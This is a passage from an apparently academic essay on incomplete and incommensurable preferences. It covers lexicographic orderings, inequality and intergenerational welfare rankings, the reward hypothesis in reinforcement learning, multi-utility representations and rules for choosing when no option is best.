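Some complete preferences have no scalar measure either. The standard example is lexicographic preferences, which rank options the way a dictionary orders words. The agent prefers whichever option has the higher first score, and looks at the second score only if the first scores are equal. If A scores 10 on the first scale and B scores 4, the agent prefers A even if B scores a million on the second. These preferences are complete because any two options differ on the first score, differ only on the second, or have the same scores on both.

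No scalar measure can represent the agent's preferences if the first score can be any real number. Suppose one did, and call it u. For each x, the agent prefers (x, 1) to (x, 0), so at least one fraction lies between u(x, 0) and u(x, 1). If z is larger than x, the agent prefers (z, 0) to (x, 1), so the whole interval for z lies above the interval for x. The intervals therefore never overlap, and each x gets a different fraction. This is impossible because there are more real numbers than fractions.

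The proof requires that the first score can take any value in a continuous range. If both scores are whole numbers from 0 to 100, the formula 101x + y works, where x is the first score and y is the second, because one extra point on the first scale adds 101 and the second scale can add at most 100. If the possible first scores are closer together, the multiplier must be larger. In a continuous range they can be arbitrarily close, so no multiplier is large enough.

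Lexicographic preferences are also discontinuous. The agent prefers (1/n, 0) to (0, 1) however large n is, but prefers (0, 1) to (0, 0), the limit of (1/n, 0) as n grows. In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu proved that complete, transitive and continuous preferences over ordinary bundles of goods can always be represented on a single numerical scale.

Options might not fit on a single scale for two different reasons. The agent may have gaps in its preferences, or it may rank every option in an order that real numbers cannot represent. Only a gap violates completeness, but people who argue that some goal is "not reducible to a number" often don't say which of the two they mean.

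### Incomes whose Lorenz curves cross

Economists often use Lorenz curves to compare how equally two societies divide their income. Each curve plots the share of total income that goes to the poorest tenth, the poorest fifth, and so on. If one society's curve is higher all the way along, its income is more equally divided. If the curves cross, this method doesn't rank either society as more equal.

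A crossing can occur with only three people. Division P splits a total of 10 into (2, 4, 4), and division Q splits the same total into (2.5, 2.5, 5). The last column gives the Gini index, a common measure of inequality that is 0 for perfect equality.

| Division | Share of the poorest person | Share of the poorest two | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| P = (2, 4, 4) | 20% | 60% | 0.133 |
| Q = (2.5, 2.5, 5) | 25% | 50% | 0.167 |

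P has the lower Gini index, but the poorest person has more in Q. To turn P into Q, one of the two people with 4 gives up 1.5. The poorest person gets 0.5 of this, which makes the division more equal, and the other person with 4 gets 1, which makes it less equal. Nearly everyone who works on inequality accepts that a transfer from a richer person to a poorer one reduces inequality, so long as the two don't swap places. But that principle doesn't determine the overall effect when one transfer reduces inequality and another increases it.

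The two shares in the table work like the two scales in the earlier example, and the Gini index is one way of weighting them. For three people, the index equals two-thirds of what remains after subtracting both shares from 1, so the shares count equally. Anyone who gives the poorest person's share more than twice the weight of the other share will judge Q more equal.

Other formulas that reward transfers to the poor also give conflicting rankings. If we add the square roots of the incomes, P wins by 5.41 to 5.40. If we add the reciprocals of the incomes, so that a lower total is better, P and Q tie at exactly 1. If we square the reciprocals before adding them, Q wins with 0.36 to P's 0.375.

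The crossing shows that the widely shared principles about inequality leave some pairs unranked, and that the Gini index ranks those pairs by adding a weighting that is not part of those principles. P and Q may still be comparable in equality, since one of these formulas may be right and the rest wrong.

### Endless streams of welfare

With three people, we can assign each person a weight to put the options on a single scale, but if the number of people is infinite, quite modest requirements rule out any numerical scale.

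Suppose a planner compares possible futures, each of which gives a welfare level to every generation, for ever. Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, traces a long utilitarian tradition of giving all generations equal weight. The philosopher Frank Ramsey thought that favouring one generation over another could only arise "merely from the weakness of the imagination". Economists turn this into two demands:

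- Equal treatment: swapping the welfare levels of any two generations makes a stream neither better nor worse.
- Improvement: raising at least one generation's welfare without lowering anyone's makes a stream better.

For a finite number of generations, total welfare satisfies both conditions. An endless stream usually has an infinite total, so another measure is needed. Zame cites a 2003 theorem by Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra that no real-valued function satisfies both conditions for endless streams.

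One proof of the theorem reuses the counting argument for lexicographic preferences and works even if welfare is always 0 or 1. Let each generation have a different fraction between 0 and 1, so that every such fraction belongs to some generation. For any real number p between 0 and 1, let S(p) be the stream in which a generation gets 1 if its fraction is below p, and 0 otherwise. Let S+(p) be the same stream with one more generation raised from 0 to 1. By the improvement demand, S+(p) gets a higher number than S(p), so there is an interval between the two numbers.

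If q is larger than p, infinitely many fractions lie between them, so S(q) has a 1 for infinitely many generations where S(p) has a 0. By equal treatment, we can move the extra 1 in S+(p) to one of those generations without changing the stream's value. S(q) is better than this rearranged stream for some generations and worse for none, so it gets a higher number than S+(p). The interval for q therefore lies above the interval for p, and once again we would need more fractions than there are.

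A scalar measure becomes possible if the planner only requires a stream to rank higher when every generation gains. Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti (2020), in *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders*, point to an example that Basu and Mitra found in 2007. When welfare comes in whole numbers from 0 upwards, for instance, the planner can rank streams by the welfare of the worst-off generation. Swapping generations doesn't affect this minimum, and raising everyone's welfare raises it. But the measure ignores gains to everyone else, even if infinitely many generations gain. Dubey and colleagues also cite a 2009 result that the impossibility returns if the planner requires gains to infinitely many generations to count.

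The planner might give up on numbers and ask only for a complete ranking. Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that such rankings exist. He started from an incomplete ranking, on which one stream is better than another if, after reordering finitely many of its generations, it is better for someone and worse for nobody. He then applied a general theorem that any ranking of this kind extends to a complete one without reversing any of its comparisons.

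However, the theorem depends on the axiom of choice, which lets us pick one member from each of infinitely many sets even when we have no rule for picking. The proof therefore shows that a complete ranking exists without producing one, and Zame proved that no other argument can avoid this. The weaker axioms behind almost all of formal economics are not enough to prove that a complete ranking satisfying the two demands exists. Even if one does exist, nobody can explicitly describe it.

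In 2010, Luc Lauwers reached a similar conclusion by a different route. He showed that any such ranking would yield a "non-Ramsey set", a family of infinite sets of whole numbers such that every infinite set of whole numbers has some infinite subsets inside the family and some outside it. The usual proof that such families exist also relies on the axiom of choice.

Zame was wrong to claim that, for almost every pair of streams, a ranking with equal treatment cannot put one strictly above the other. Greinecker and Nielsen refuted this in a correction, also titled *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, by proving that some complete rankings satisfy both demands and are strict for almost every pair. They confirmed that Zame's other theorems stand, so no planner could ever consult such a ranking.

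The rules that people can write down leave some pairs of streams unranked. The overtaking criterion, which Zame lists among the familiar rules, ranks one stream above another if its running total eventually moves ahead by some fixed amount and stays at least that far ahead. It ranks neither x = (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) nor y = (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) above the other, because the running total of x is ahead by 1 after the first generation, level after the second, ahead again after the third, and so on for ever.

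If we give the first generation in y a welfare of 1 instead of 0, the sweetened stream, y+ = (1, 1, 0, 1, ...), is better than y because it stays ahead by 1. But y+ alternates between being level with x and being ahead by 1, so it is not better than x. This is the same pattern as in the career case, and it comes from a precise mathematical rule, without ignorance or vagueness.

### When one reward signal is enough

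A person who designs a machine to do a task often has several goals at once. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and the reward at each step is a single number. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that we can well think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected total of this reward.

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly which goals the hypothesis covers. They treat a goal as a preference over lotteries whose outcomes are histories, or records of everything the system observed and did. A suitable reward function exists if and only if the preference satisfies five axioms. Four of them are von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms of completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity.

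The first four axioms guarantee a utility for each whole history. We could then define the reward for a step as how much it changes that utility, but calculating that reward might require the entire history so far. The fifth axiom guarantees a reward that depends only on the latest observation and action.

Suppose a step t is followed by one of two continuations, A or B. The axiom requires that putting t first multiplies the strength of the agent's preference between A and B by a discount factor γ(t), which is between 0 and 1 and is the same whatever A and B are. The utility of t followed by a history h is then r(t) + γ(t)u(h), where r(t) is the reward for the step. If A is worth 10, B is worth 6, the reward is 2 and the discount factor is one half, then t followed by A is worth 7 and t followed by B is worth 5, so the difference shrinks from 4 to 2.

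Bowling and colleagues discuss an autonomous taxi whose designer cares about safety, timeliness and energy use. If the designer has a preferential gap between a slightly safer journey and a slightly quicker one, no reward function can represent the goal. Whether there is a gap depends on how the designer combines the three objectives, and several ways of combining them give complete preferences.

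| The designer's goal | Axiom that fails |
|---|---|
| Trade the objectives off at fixed rates | None |
| Put safety first and use speed only to break ties | Continuity |
| Maximise income, provided that expected safety is high enough | Independence and continuity |
| Act differently in two places, in either order | The fifth axiom |
| Leave some trade-offs unsettled | Completeness |

The third goal is the least obvious. Suppose that a plan is acceptable if its expected safety score is at least 0, that the designer ranks acceptable plans by expected income, and that any acceptable plan beats any unacceptable one. Plan F has income 1 and safety 0. Plan G has income 3 and safety −1, so it is unacceptable and the designer prefers F. Now mix each of them equally with a very safe plan that has income 1 and safety 1. The mixture with F has expected income 1 and safety 0.5, while the mixture with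 G has income 2 and safety 0. Both are acceptable, so the designer now prefers the one with G. That violates independence, although the designer has had a definite preference throughout. (We can assume that unacceptable plans all tie.)

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel et al., 2024) concludes that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis can encode only goals that involve neither incomparability nor incommensurability. This is right about incomparability but not about incommensurability in Chang's sense, because a designer can rank every pair of journeys even if safety and punctuality have no common unit. If those rankings satisfy the axioms, they imply an exchange rate between the two, but the rate describes the designer's preferences and need not measure any quantity they have in common.

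*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) argues against completeness from biology. It holds that living things ultimately aim to persist and replicate, and that evolution serves this goal by creating new niches, not by improving everything along one dimension. Grass and grasshoppers, for example, both succeed, and there is no fact about which is better. The paper infers that the terminal goals of adaptive agents have no complete ordering, so no scalar reward can represent them.

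Bowling and colleagues' completeness axiom applies to one agent's preferences over its own possible histories, so a biologist's inability to rank grass against grasshoppers doesn't show that either has incomplete preferences. Hamidi and Deacon also describe survival as a threshold that an organism either meets or misses. A pure threshold gives a complete ranking with two levels, in which all the ways of surviving tie. To show that completeness fails, they would need evidence that an agent regards one way of surviving as neither better than, worse than, nor equal to another.

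Their argument is stronger for the organism's everyday needs, such as keeping its temperature and acidity within safe limits. They accept that "multiplicity alone does not defeat the reward hypothesis", because a fixed formula could combine several drives into one number. They argue instead that these drives work as limits, like the safety limit on the taxi, and so violate independence. That seems plausible, but violating independence is a different failure from incompleteness.

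### Can we not just choose the weights?

A practical person may find all this too fussy. We could pick some weights, add everything up, and get on with it.

For a finite menu, any transitive preferences with gaps can be extended to a complete ranking that preserves every existing preference, but there are usually several such rankings. In the two-scale example, a weight of 0.4 on the first scale gives 7.6 to B, 7.4 to A+ and 6.4 to A, so the order is B, A+, A. At 0.45 the order is A+, B, A, and at 0.6 it is A+, A, B. The agent prefers A+ to A, and every weight preserves that, but the agent's preferences don't determine where B goes, so whoever picks the weight decides. It may be sensible to let someone do so, and reasonable people may be free to pick different weights, but the resulting scale doesn't measure preferences the agent already had.

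If infinitely many generations in an endless stream have positive weights, and the weights have a finite total, the weights must shrink towards zero. Suppose each generation counts for 1% less than the one before. The discounted total is then a valid scalar measure, but it counts the welfare of people a hundred generations away at about 37% of ours. Swapping the welfare levels of two generations can change the total, so a planner who uses it no longer treats generations equally. No choice of weights can represent lexicographic preferences over a continuum.

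Kirk (2026), in *Continuation—Performance Decomposition in Dynamic Games with Irreversible Failure*, raises a related problem about outcomes such as bankruptcy, after which there are no further payoffs to add up. Kirk accepts that an analyst can always assign failure an arbitrary value, but points out that different values lead to different rankings. Suppose a cautious strategy earns 8 for certain, while a bold one earns 10 with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes bankrupt. The bold strategy has an expected value of 9 if bankruptcy counts as 0, which ranks it above the cautious one, but only 7 if bankruptcy counts as −20, which ranks it below.

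Kirk's own solution is to compare the chances of survival first and look at performance only when those are equal. This lexicographic ranking can compare any two options, but it doesn't place them on a single scale. Kirk derives it from the strong requirement that rankings must not depend on the value assigned to failure. A business owner who would accept a one-in-a-million risk of bankruptcy to double profits thinks failure is bad, but not infinitely bad, and has no reason to accept that requirement. The example shows that someone has to decide how bad failure is.

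### A utility that works in one direction

Utility numbers can still be useful if they only have to meet weaker conditions. Aumann's theory without completeness requires only that u(X) be greater than u(Y) when the agent prefers X to Y, and that the two values be equal when the agent is indifferent. The reverse need not hold, so a higher number does not imply a preference.

Under the strict rule for the two scales, the sum of the scores is a one-way utility. A and B each total 14, and A+ and B+ each total 16. An agent that picks the option with the highest total always gets an undominated one, because any option it preferred to that one would have a higher total. This is useful when an agent only needs an acceptable choice.

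However, we can't tell from the four numbers alone where the agent has a preference and where it has a gap. A+ is two points above both A and B, but the agent prefers it only to A. A and B have equal numbers, but the agent isn't indifferent between them.

Maximizing a one-way utility can also exclude undominated options. Suppose the menu is A, B and C = (6, 6). The agent can't rank C against either of the others, so all three are undominated. But C's scores sum to 12, which is less than the highest sum, and no other weighting would put C first. With weights that add up to 1, C is always worth 6, while either A or B is worth at least 7. If the agent instead uses the lower of the two scores, which is also a one-way utility under the strict rule, C ranks first, with 6 against 4. So choosing a one-way utility raises the same problem as choosing weights.

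### Representation by a set of utilities

To keep all the information in incomplete preferences, we need more than one number per option. We can represent the preferences with a set of utility functions. The agent weakly prefers X to Y exactly when every function in the set gives X at least as high a number as Y. If two functions disagree about which option is higher, the agent does not rank X and Y. Efe Ok developed this approach in 2002 for preferences over options with certain outcomes.

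If an agent's preferences are transitive and the agent weakly prefers every option to itself, there is always a set of functions such that X ≽ Y exactly when every function gives X at least as high a value as Y. For each option Z, define a function that gives 1 to the options the agent ranks at least as high as Z, and 0 to the rest. If X ≽ Y, transitivity ensures that X gets a 1 wherever Y does. Conversely, if X gets a 1 wherever Y does, then X gets a 1 from the function for Y, so X ≽ Y. This set is not very informative, since it just writes out the preferences as a table of ones and zeros. A useful representation has fewer functions, or functions with more structure.

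The less strict rule for the two scales gives a more useful set, with one function for every weight from 1/3 to 2/3. A weighted total changes in a straight line as the weight changes, so if one option is ahead at both ends it is ahead everywhere in between. Two functions are therefore enough for the four options. At a weight of 1/3, A gets 6, B gets 8, A+ gets 7 and B+ gets 9. At 2/3 they get 8, 6, 9 and 7. (When two options are level at one end, the two functions give a preference where the rule leaves a gap, but none of the four options is in that position.)

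For lotteries, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved that each function in the set can be an expected utility. Hara, Ok and Riella (2015), in *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*, start from weaker assumptions. If preferences satisfy only independence and rank every lottery at least as high as itself, a set of groups of utility functions represents them. The agent weakly prefers one lottery to another when each group contains at least one function that gives the first lottery at least as high an expected utility. Adding continuity and transitivity gives the Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok result, because each group can then be reduced to a single function, and the first lottery must have at least as high an expected utility under every function. Adding completeness as well leaves one function, which is von Neumann and Morgenstern's result.

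It can be hard to tell how many functions are necessary. Suppose a job can come with a flat, a car or a pension, and an applicant prefers one package to another only if it contains everything in the other and something more. Consider the six packages with either one or two perks. She can't rank the flat alone against the car and pension together, so some function must put the flat higher. Likewise, some function must put the car above the flat and pension together, and some function must put the pension above the flat and car together.

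No function can meet two of these requirements. A function that ranks the flat above the car with the pension must also rank the flat above the car alone. It cannot also rank the car above the flat with the pension, because it would then have to rank the car above the flat. This example therefore needs three functions, one for each requirement.

For larger sets of options, *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) notes that finding the smallest number of functions is NP-hard. No known method avoids enormous running times in the worst cases, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Even deciding whether three functions are enough is NP-hard in general.

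Drago and colleagues want to learn a set of utilities from people who compare pairs of behaviours and may answer that a pair is incomparable. They assume that the engineer already knows how many objectives, such as speed and safety, are involved. They also set aside cases where people cannot decide because the question is ambiguous or the information is poor. In practice, an analyst who mistook this kind of confusion for a conflict between objectives could add an objective that nobody has.

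### Gaps from beliefs and gaps from tastes

An agent can have a gap even with a single objective, if it is unsure how likely the outcomes are. Suppose someone cares only about money, values each pound equally, and can have either £5 for certain or £10 if it rains tomorrow. She thinks the chance of rain is between 40% and 60%, but has no more precise belief. The bet is worth £4 if the chance is 40% and £6 if it is 60%. On the theory that Truman Bewley proposed in 1986, she prefers one option to another only if it is better at every probability in that range. So she has a gap between the bet and the £5.

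In this case the set contains several probabilities and one utility function. Aumann's theory and that of Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok instead use known probabilities and several utility functions. Better weather data could resolve the uncertainty about rain, but it wouldn't help someone who can't choose between law and music.

In *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, Nau (2006) considers agents whose beliefs and tastes are both imprecise. One approach uses a set of probabilities and a separate set of utilities, and combines every probability with every utility. A more general approach uses a set of probability-utility pairs.

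Whether beliefs and tastes come in fixed pairs or can be combined freely can decide whether an agent's preferences have a gap. Suppose the agent must choose between a sure thing worth 5 and a bet that wins a prize if it rains. In one pair, the chance of rain is 40% and the prize is worth 15. In the other, the chance is 60% and the prize is worth 10. The bet is worth 6 in both pairs, so the agent prefers it. But combining beliefs and tastes freely also allows a 40% chance of a prize worth 10. The bet is then worth only 4, less than the sure thing, which creates a gap.

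Nau observes that analysts often assess a person's beliefs and values independently, which leads naturally to a model with a separate set for each. They may therefore report gaps in the person's preferences that don't exist.

Separating beliefs from tastes is also harder in principle when preferences are incomplete. The value of a prize may depend on the state of the world, as an umbrella is worth more in the rain. A standard axiom requires, roughly, that the agent's ranking of prizes be the same in every state. If preferences are complete and satisfy this axiom, one probability distribution and one utility function that does not vary with the state can represent the agent.

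Nau proved that without completeness, the same axiom guarantees only that at least one member of the set assigns each prize the same value in every state. Other members may assign values that vary by state, and he needed a stronger axiom to exclude them. Duarte (2026), in *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe—Aumann Representation*, faces the same problem in a theory where the consequences of an act are quantum measurements, and also has to add a stronger condition.

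## Choosing once when no option is best

A set of utilities can accurately represent the gaps in an agent's preferences, but the agent still has to choose an option. Suppose the person choosing between law and music gets a third offer, a part-time legal job that leaves her free to play in a semi-professional orchestra. The menu is now A = (10, 4), B = (4, 10) and M = (6, 6), where M is the option called C earlier. Under the strict rule, she has a preferential gap between every pair.

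Five rules for choosing from this menu give five different answers.

| Rule | What she may take |
|---|---|
| Optimisation: take an option at least as good as every alternative | Nothing |
| Maximisation (Sen): take any undominated option | A, B or M |
| Levi's rule: take an option that is best on some weighting of the scales | A or B |
| Worst-case rule: take the option whose lowest score is highest | M |
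| Inertia (Bewley): keep what you have unless every scale favours a change | Whichever she already has |

### Best, or just not worse

Optimisation, the view that a person may choose only a best option, seems like common sense when a best option exists. When none does, it would seem to forbid every option, which is absurd because the person has to choose something. Moon explains that defenders of optimisation avoid this by holding that the options are neither permissible nor impermissible. On this view, the person has no rational guidance and has to "plump" for one.

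In Moon's version of this view, an option is impermissible only if it is worse than every alternative. This rules out too little. On a menu of A, A+ = (11, 5) and B, A is permissible because it is not worse than B, even though A+ is higher than A on both scales. A defender could instead rule out any option that is worse than some alternative. But she would then have to plump for A+ or B, the same options that Sen's rule allows. The only remaining dispute would be whether her choice counts as justified.

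Chang thinks that a justified choice needs some positive relation between the options, such as being better, equal or on a par, whereas "not worse" only means that a relation is missing. In defence of Sen's rule, Nien-hê Hsieh argues that it captures the intuition that choosing a worse option is unjustified, and that critics therefore have the burden of proof. But defenders of optimisation share that intuition, so it doesn't favour either view. Raz has a better argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises: if there are good reasons for each option, those reasons justify choosing either. A fulfilling life in music is still a good reason to take B even though law pays well.

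Sen's rule also has the practical advantage that an agent can follow it even when there is no best outcome, as *Decision Theory for Agents with Incomplete Preferences* (2013) notes.

The drawback of Sen's rule is that it permits many options. If ten options have random, unrelated scores, on average about three of them are undominated on two scales, about five on three scales and about seven on four. With a dozen criteria, she could take almost any option. Someone might also wrongly infer that the options are equally good because she may take any of them. They would then expect a small pay rise to settle the choice between law and music, but it won't.

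### Best on a single weighting

The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter test, E-admissibility, for people who have a range of probabilities in mind instead of one. An option passes if it has the highest expected utility under at least one probability in the range. Decision theorists call Sen's rule maximality when they apply it to the same range, or "Walley–Sen" maximality, as in *On a notion of independence proposed by Teddy Seidenfeld* (2021). *Archimedean Choice Functions* (2020) points out that both rules reduce to ordinary expected utility when the range contains only one probability.

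The same test works with weightings of the two scales. M beats A only when the weight on the first scale is below 1/3, and it beats B only when that weight is above 2/3. No weighting meets both conditions, so M never comes first. Sen's rule allows M because one weighting ranks it above A and another ranks it above B. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) describes the difference using probabilities: under maximality, the probability that supports an option may change with the rival, whereas Levi's rule requires a single probability that supports the option against every rival. Any option that passes Levi's test therefore passes Sen's too.

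If she takes M, she could have done better whatever the exchange rate between security and fulfilment. Jurors who each used a different weighting would all agree that M is not the best choice, though they would disagree about whether to take A or B. Tossing a coin between A and B would average 7 on each scale, which looks better than M if averages are the right way to judge gambles.

The case against M depends on comparing all three options together. If the only options are A and M, Levi's rule allows M, because M is best when the first scale has little weight. The rule also allows M if the only options are B and M. An adviser who asks her to compare M with A, and then M with B, will therefore find no reason to drop it. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* notes that Levi's rule doesn't produce even an incomplete ordering of the options. An analyst can discard the dominated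 options and then use a linear program to check, for each remaining option, whether any single weighting makes it best.

The range of weightings also matters. If she is sure that the first scale deserves between 40% and 60% of the weight, A and B are each worth at least 6.4 throughout that range, while M is worth 6. M is then dominated, so Sen's rule excludes it too.

A more serious problem is that a weighted sum treats every point on a scale as worth the same. Someone might reasonably mind a drop from 6 to 4 more than a drop from 10 to 8. She could use the harmonic mean (two divided by the sum of the reciprocals), which gives A and B about 5.7 each and M 6. If that function belongs in her set of utilities, Levi's rule allows M. If the set contains every function that respects her existing preferences, each undominated option comes first on at least one of them, and Levi's rule allows the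 same options as Sen's. So anyone who uses Levi's rule to reject a compromise needs a reason to think that every point on a scale is worth the same.

Comparing only the range of values that each option could have would be the opposite mistake. *Nonlinear desirability theory* (2022) describes a rule that does this, interval dominance, which rejects an option only if its whole range lies below another's. The ranges of A and A+ overlap, so interval dominance has the same fault as Gert's ranges: it would let her choose A even when A+ is available.

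### Guarding against the worst case

A cautious chooser might take the option whose lowest value across the range is highest. Decision theorists call this rule Γ-maximin (gamma-maximin). If every weighting is possible, an option's lowest value is its lower score, which is 4 for A and B and 6 for M. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) compares the rule to a game against nature, in which nature picks whichever probabilities hurt the chooser most. Γ-maximin is the chooser's best strategy in that game.

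Usually no opponent is trying to make things turn out badly, so the rule needs another justification. Moon discusses three conditions under which John Rawls, who used a maximin rule to argue for his principles of justice, thought such a rule would be plausible: the chooser has little or no idea of the probabilities, she cares little about gaining more than the guaranteed minimum, and the other options could have outcomes she can hardly accept. M looks sensible if a 4 for security means that she can't pay the rent, but if it means fewer holidays, choosing M gives up a lot to avoid a minor loss. The rule would also select M over an option that scored 1,000 on one scale and 5 on the other.

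Γ-maximin compares amounts of a single utility when the uncertainty is about probabilities, but when it is about how to weigh two goods, the rule compares 4 points of fulfilment with 6 points of security, which requires the exchange rate that she doesn't have. Suppose she marks fulfilment out of 200 instead of 20. A becomes (10, 40), B becomes (4, 100) and M becomes (6, 60). The lowest scores are now 10, 4 and 6, so the rule picks A, though nothing about the careers has changed. Sen's and Levi's rules still allow the same options.

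The worst-case rule also implicitly treats law and music as comparable. A and B tie at 4, and A+ beats B by 5 to 4, so a small pay rise now decides the choice. Anyone who thinks law and music really can't be ranked has reason to be suspicious of this result.

### Keeping what you have

Bewley added an inertia assumption to his theory of preferences: a person keeps the status quo unless she prefers an alternative to it. She prefers the alternative only if it is better under every probability she has in mind, so she will often keep what she has. In the two-scale example, the alternative must be better on both scales, so if she already has A, B or M, she keeps it.

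The starting point can matter even when she should clearly move. Suppose her current job scores (3, 3). Then A, B and M all improve on it on both scales, so she may take any of them and needs another rule to choose between them. If her job scores (5, 5), A and B are each worse than it on one scale, where they score 4. Only M improves on both, so she has to take the compromise.

Inertia saves effort, and it prevents repeated trades from leaving her with something worse than she started with. Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, contrast Bewley's model with a permissive opposite that Ehud Lehrer and Roee Teper studied, in which one favourable probability distribution is enough for a weak preference. Those preferences are complete but not transitive. A person who switched whenever one weighting favoured switching could trade A+ for B and then B for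 A.

The danger of inertia is that a person who keeps what she has whenever no alternative is better may start to think of it as better. If her employer enrols her in a pension plan by default, she keeps it, so whoever set the default has in effect chosen for her. The status quo is also often unclear. A graduate with three job offers and no current job might have no status quo, or her status quo might be unemployment, in which case all three offers are improvements. Having to move house or retrain is a good reason to stay put, but it belongs in the scores given to the options. A person who includes it in those scores and also adopts a rule against switching has counted it twice.

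### Picking or deliberating

Sen's rule leaves her with three options and Levi's with two. She can pick one arbitrarily, or keep thinking until she forms a preference.

Picking is fine for small choices. Moon describes a diner who can afford either the carpaccio or the cannoli, and finds that neither seems better. She would be better off picking one and eating it than spending the evening trying to decide. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson similarly thinks it makes sense to leave room for whims and moods on a free Sunday afternoon.

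Some people would stop even earlier and accept the first option that is good enough. If good enough means at least 4 on each scale, she can take any of the three, but if it means at least 5, she can take only M. This can be a sensible way to limit a search. Michael Slote defends the more radical view that we sometimes have reason to settle for enough even when we know something better is available. On that view she might turn down A+ for A, which neither optimisation nor Sen's rule permits.

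Picking a career arbitrarily seems wrong. Hsieh argues that success in a career may depend on commitment, and on having a favourable attitude to whatever makes that career worth choosing. A coin toss doesn't provide either. In Chang's theory, the chooser can provide them herself. Chang distinguishes the reasons we find in the options from "will-based" reasons, which we create by committing ourselves. If law and music are on a par, the reasons the chooser finds in them can't settle the choice. She can then commit to music, which gives her a new reason to be a musician and to turn down an offer from a law firm next year.

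On Chang's view, we can create reasons by committing to an option only when the reasons we find can no longer guide us, so committing to a plainly worse job cannot create a reason to take it. She has more trouble explaining why the person commits to music rather than law. If nothing favours music beforehand, committing to it looks a lot like picking it. The difference may only appear afterwards. When the law firm calls again, only someone who committed to music has a special reason to refuse. Broome accepts that choosing an option sometimes makes it more valuable, but he doubts that it always does.

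A person who keeps deliberating between careers until she has a preference may form one only because she is tired of the question, and then mistake it for a discovery about which career was better. Deliberation is worth continuing while she is still learning about the options or what living with them would be like. After that, more thinking mostly helps her get used to a decision, which can still be useful if she has to live with it for decades.

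Private commitment doesn't help much when other people bear the consequences. In *Problems of Incommensurability*, Boot (2017) describes a health authority that can afford to treat only 500 of 1,000 patients. Half have a serious form of a disease, and each would gain one quality-adjusted life year (a year of life in full health) from treatment. The other half have a milder form but would gain two years each. The authority can treat those in greatest need, for a total gain of 500 years, or those who would benefit most, for a total gain of 1,000. Boot argues that reason doesn't determine how much weight need and benefit each deserve, so a fully justified and impartial decision is impossible.

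The authority could also treat 250 patients from each group, for a total gain of 750 years. If the two scales are the number of seriously ill patients treated and the total years gained, this compromise does better than M did, because it lies halfway between the other two policies. Levi's rule therefore allows it, but only at the one weighting where all three policies tie.

Boot seems right that no calculation can show the patients who miss out that the other group had the stronger claim. But the authority can still rule out policies that are worse on both counts, and it can choose among the rest by a vote or a lottery whose rules it publishes in advance. If an official just picked, as a diner might pick the cannoli, she would still owe the patients an explanation, and nobody could check whether her picks kept favouring people like herself.

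### When one option may secretly be better

A chooser may not know whether she faces ontological or epistemic incommensurability. Moon proposes a rule for this situation and illustrates it with the judges of a book prize, who are choosing among two historical novels and a magical realist one. They can see that one historical novel is slightly better than the other, but they can't rank the magical realist novel against either.

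If the incommensurability is ontological, Sen's rule allows the judges to choose either the magical realist novel or the better historical one. If it is epistemic, there is a true ranking that they can't see. Moon thinks they then have no basis for assigning probabilities to the possible rankings, so they can't maximise expected value. He recommends a worst-case rule based only on each book's place in the ranking. The magical realist novel or the weaker historical novel might be the worst of the three, but the better historical novel can't be, because it always ranks above the weaker one. The judges should therefore choose the better historical novel.

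Moon combines the two cases using what he calls the stringency norm, which says that if one rule forbids everything another forbids and more, the chooser should follow the stricter one. Giving the prize to the better historical novel satisfies both rules, while giving it to the magical realist novel satisfies only Sen's. Since the judges can follow the stricter rule without breaking the laxer one, Moon thinks it doesn't matter how strong their doubt is. They have to choose the historical novel even if they are 99.9% sure that the incommensurability is ontological.

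On the menu of A, B and M, where she can't rank any pair, Moon's rule allows all three, because any of them might be the worst. (Γ-maximin picks M only because it uses the scores.) Moon's rule has an odd consequence for people who accept optimisation. They may choose either A or B if they have even a slight doubt about whether the two are truly incomparable, but neither is permissible once that doubt disappears.

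The main objection is that Moon's rule lets the choice between two options depend on a third that nobody would choose. She may take A or B when they are the only options. If we add B− = (3, 9), which is worse than B on both scales but which she can't rank against A, she has to take B, because B can no longer come last and A still can. If we add A− = (9, 3) instead, she has to take A. Neither addition gives her new information about how A compares with B. A salesman could get her to buy B by putting a slightly worse version next to it.

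Moon defends the worst-case rule by arguing that taking a risk needs a justification, and that there is none without probabilities. Avoiding last place is a kind of guarantee, but adding a worse novel to a shortlist doesn't make the others any better. The general principle is also doubtful. Peter Vranas, who was on Moon's dissertation committee, suggested a choice between a gamble that pays $0 or $1 and another that loses $1 or pays $2, with all the probabilities unknown. Moon is inclined to insist on the safer gamble, but risking a dollar doesn't seem irrational.

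An easy repair is to remove the dominated options before applying Moon's rule. B− then drops out, and she may take A or B as before. But she never prefers one undominated option to another. If none of them are tied, each might be the worst, so the repaired rule allows all of them, just as Sen's does.

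## Choosing between gambles on incomparable outcomes

Sen's rule and its rivals assume that the chooser knows what each option will give her, but most real choices are gambles. Law school, for example, may lead to a partnership or to heavy debt. *Take the sugar* (Hare 2010) describes a puzzle about gambles whose prizes cannot be ranked. Someone tosses a coin out of the chooser's sight to decide which of two opaque boxes gets item A and which gets item B, then adds a dollar to the right-hand box. The chooser has a preferential gap between A and B, and adding a dollar to either item would not make her prefer it to the other. She can take only one box, and the puzzle is whether she has to take the one with the dollar.

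The four options from the two-scale example give a version with numbers, in which the sweetening is one point on each scale.

| | Heads | Tails | Average on each scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweetened gamble | A+ = (11, 5) | B+ = (5, 11) | 8 |
| Plain gamble | B = (4, 10) | A = (10, 4) | 7 |

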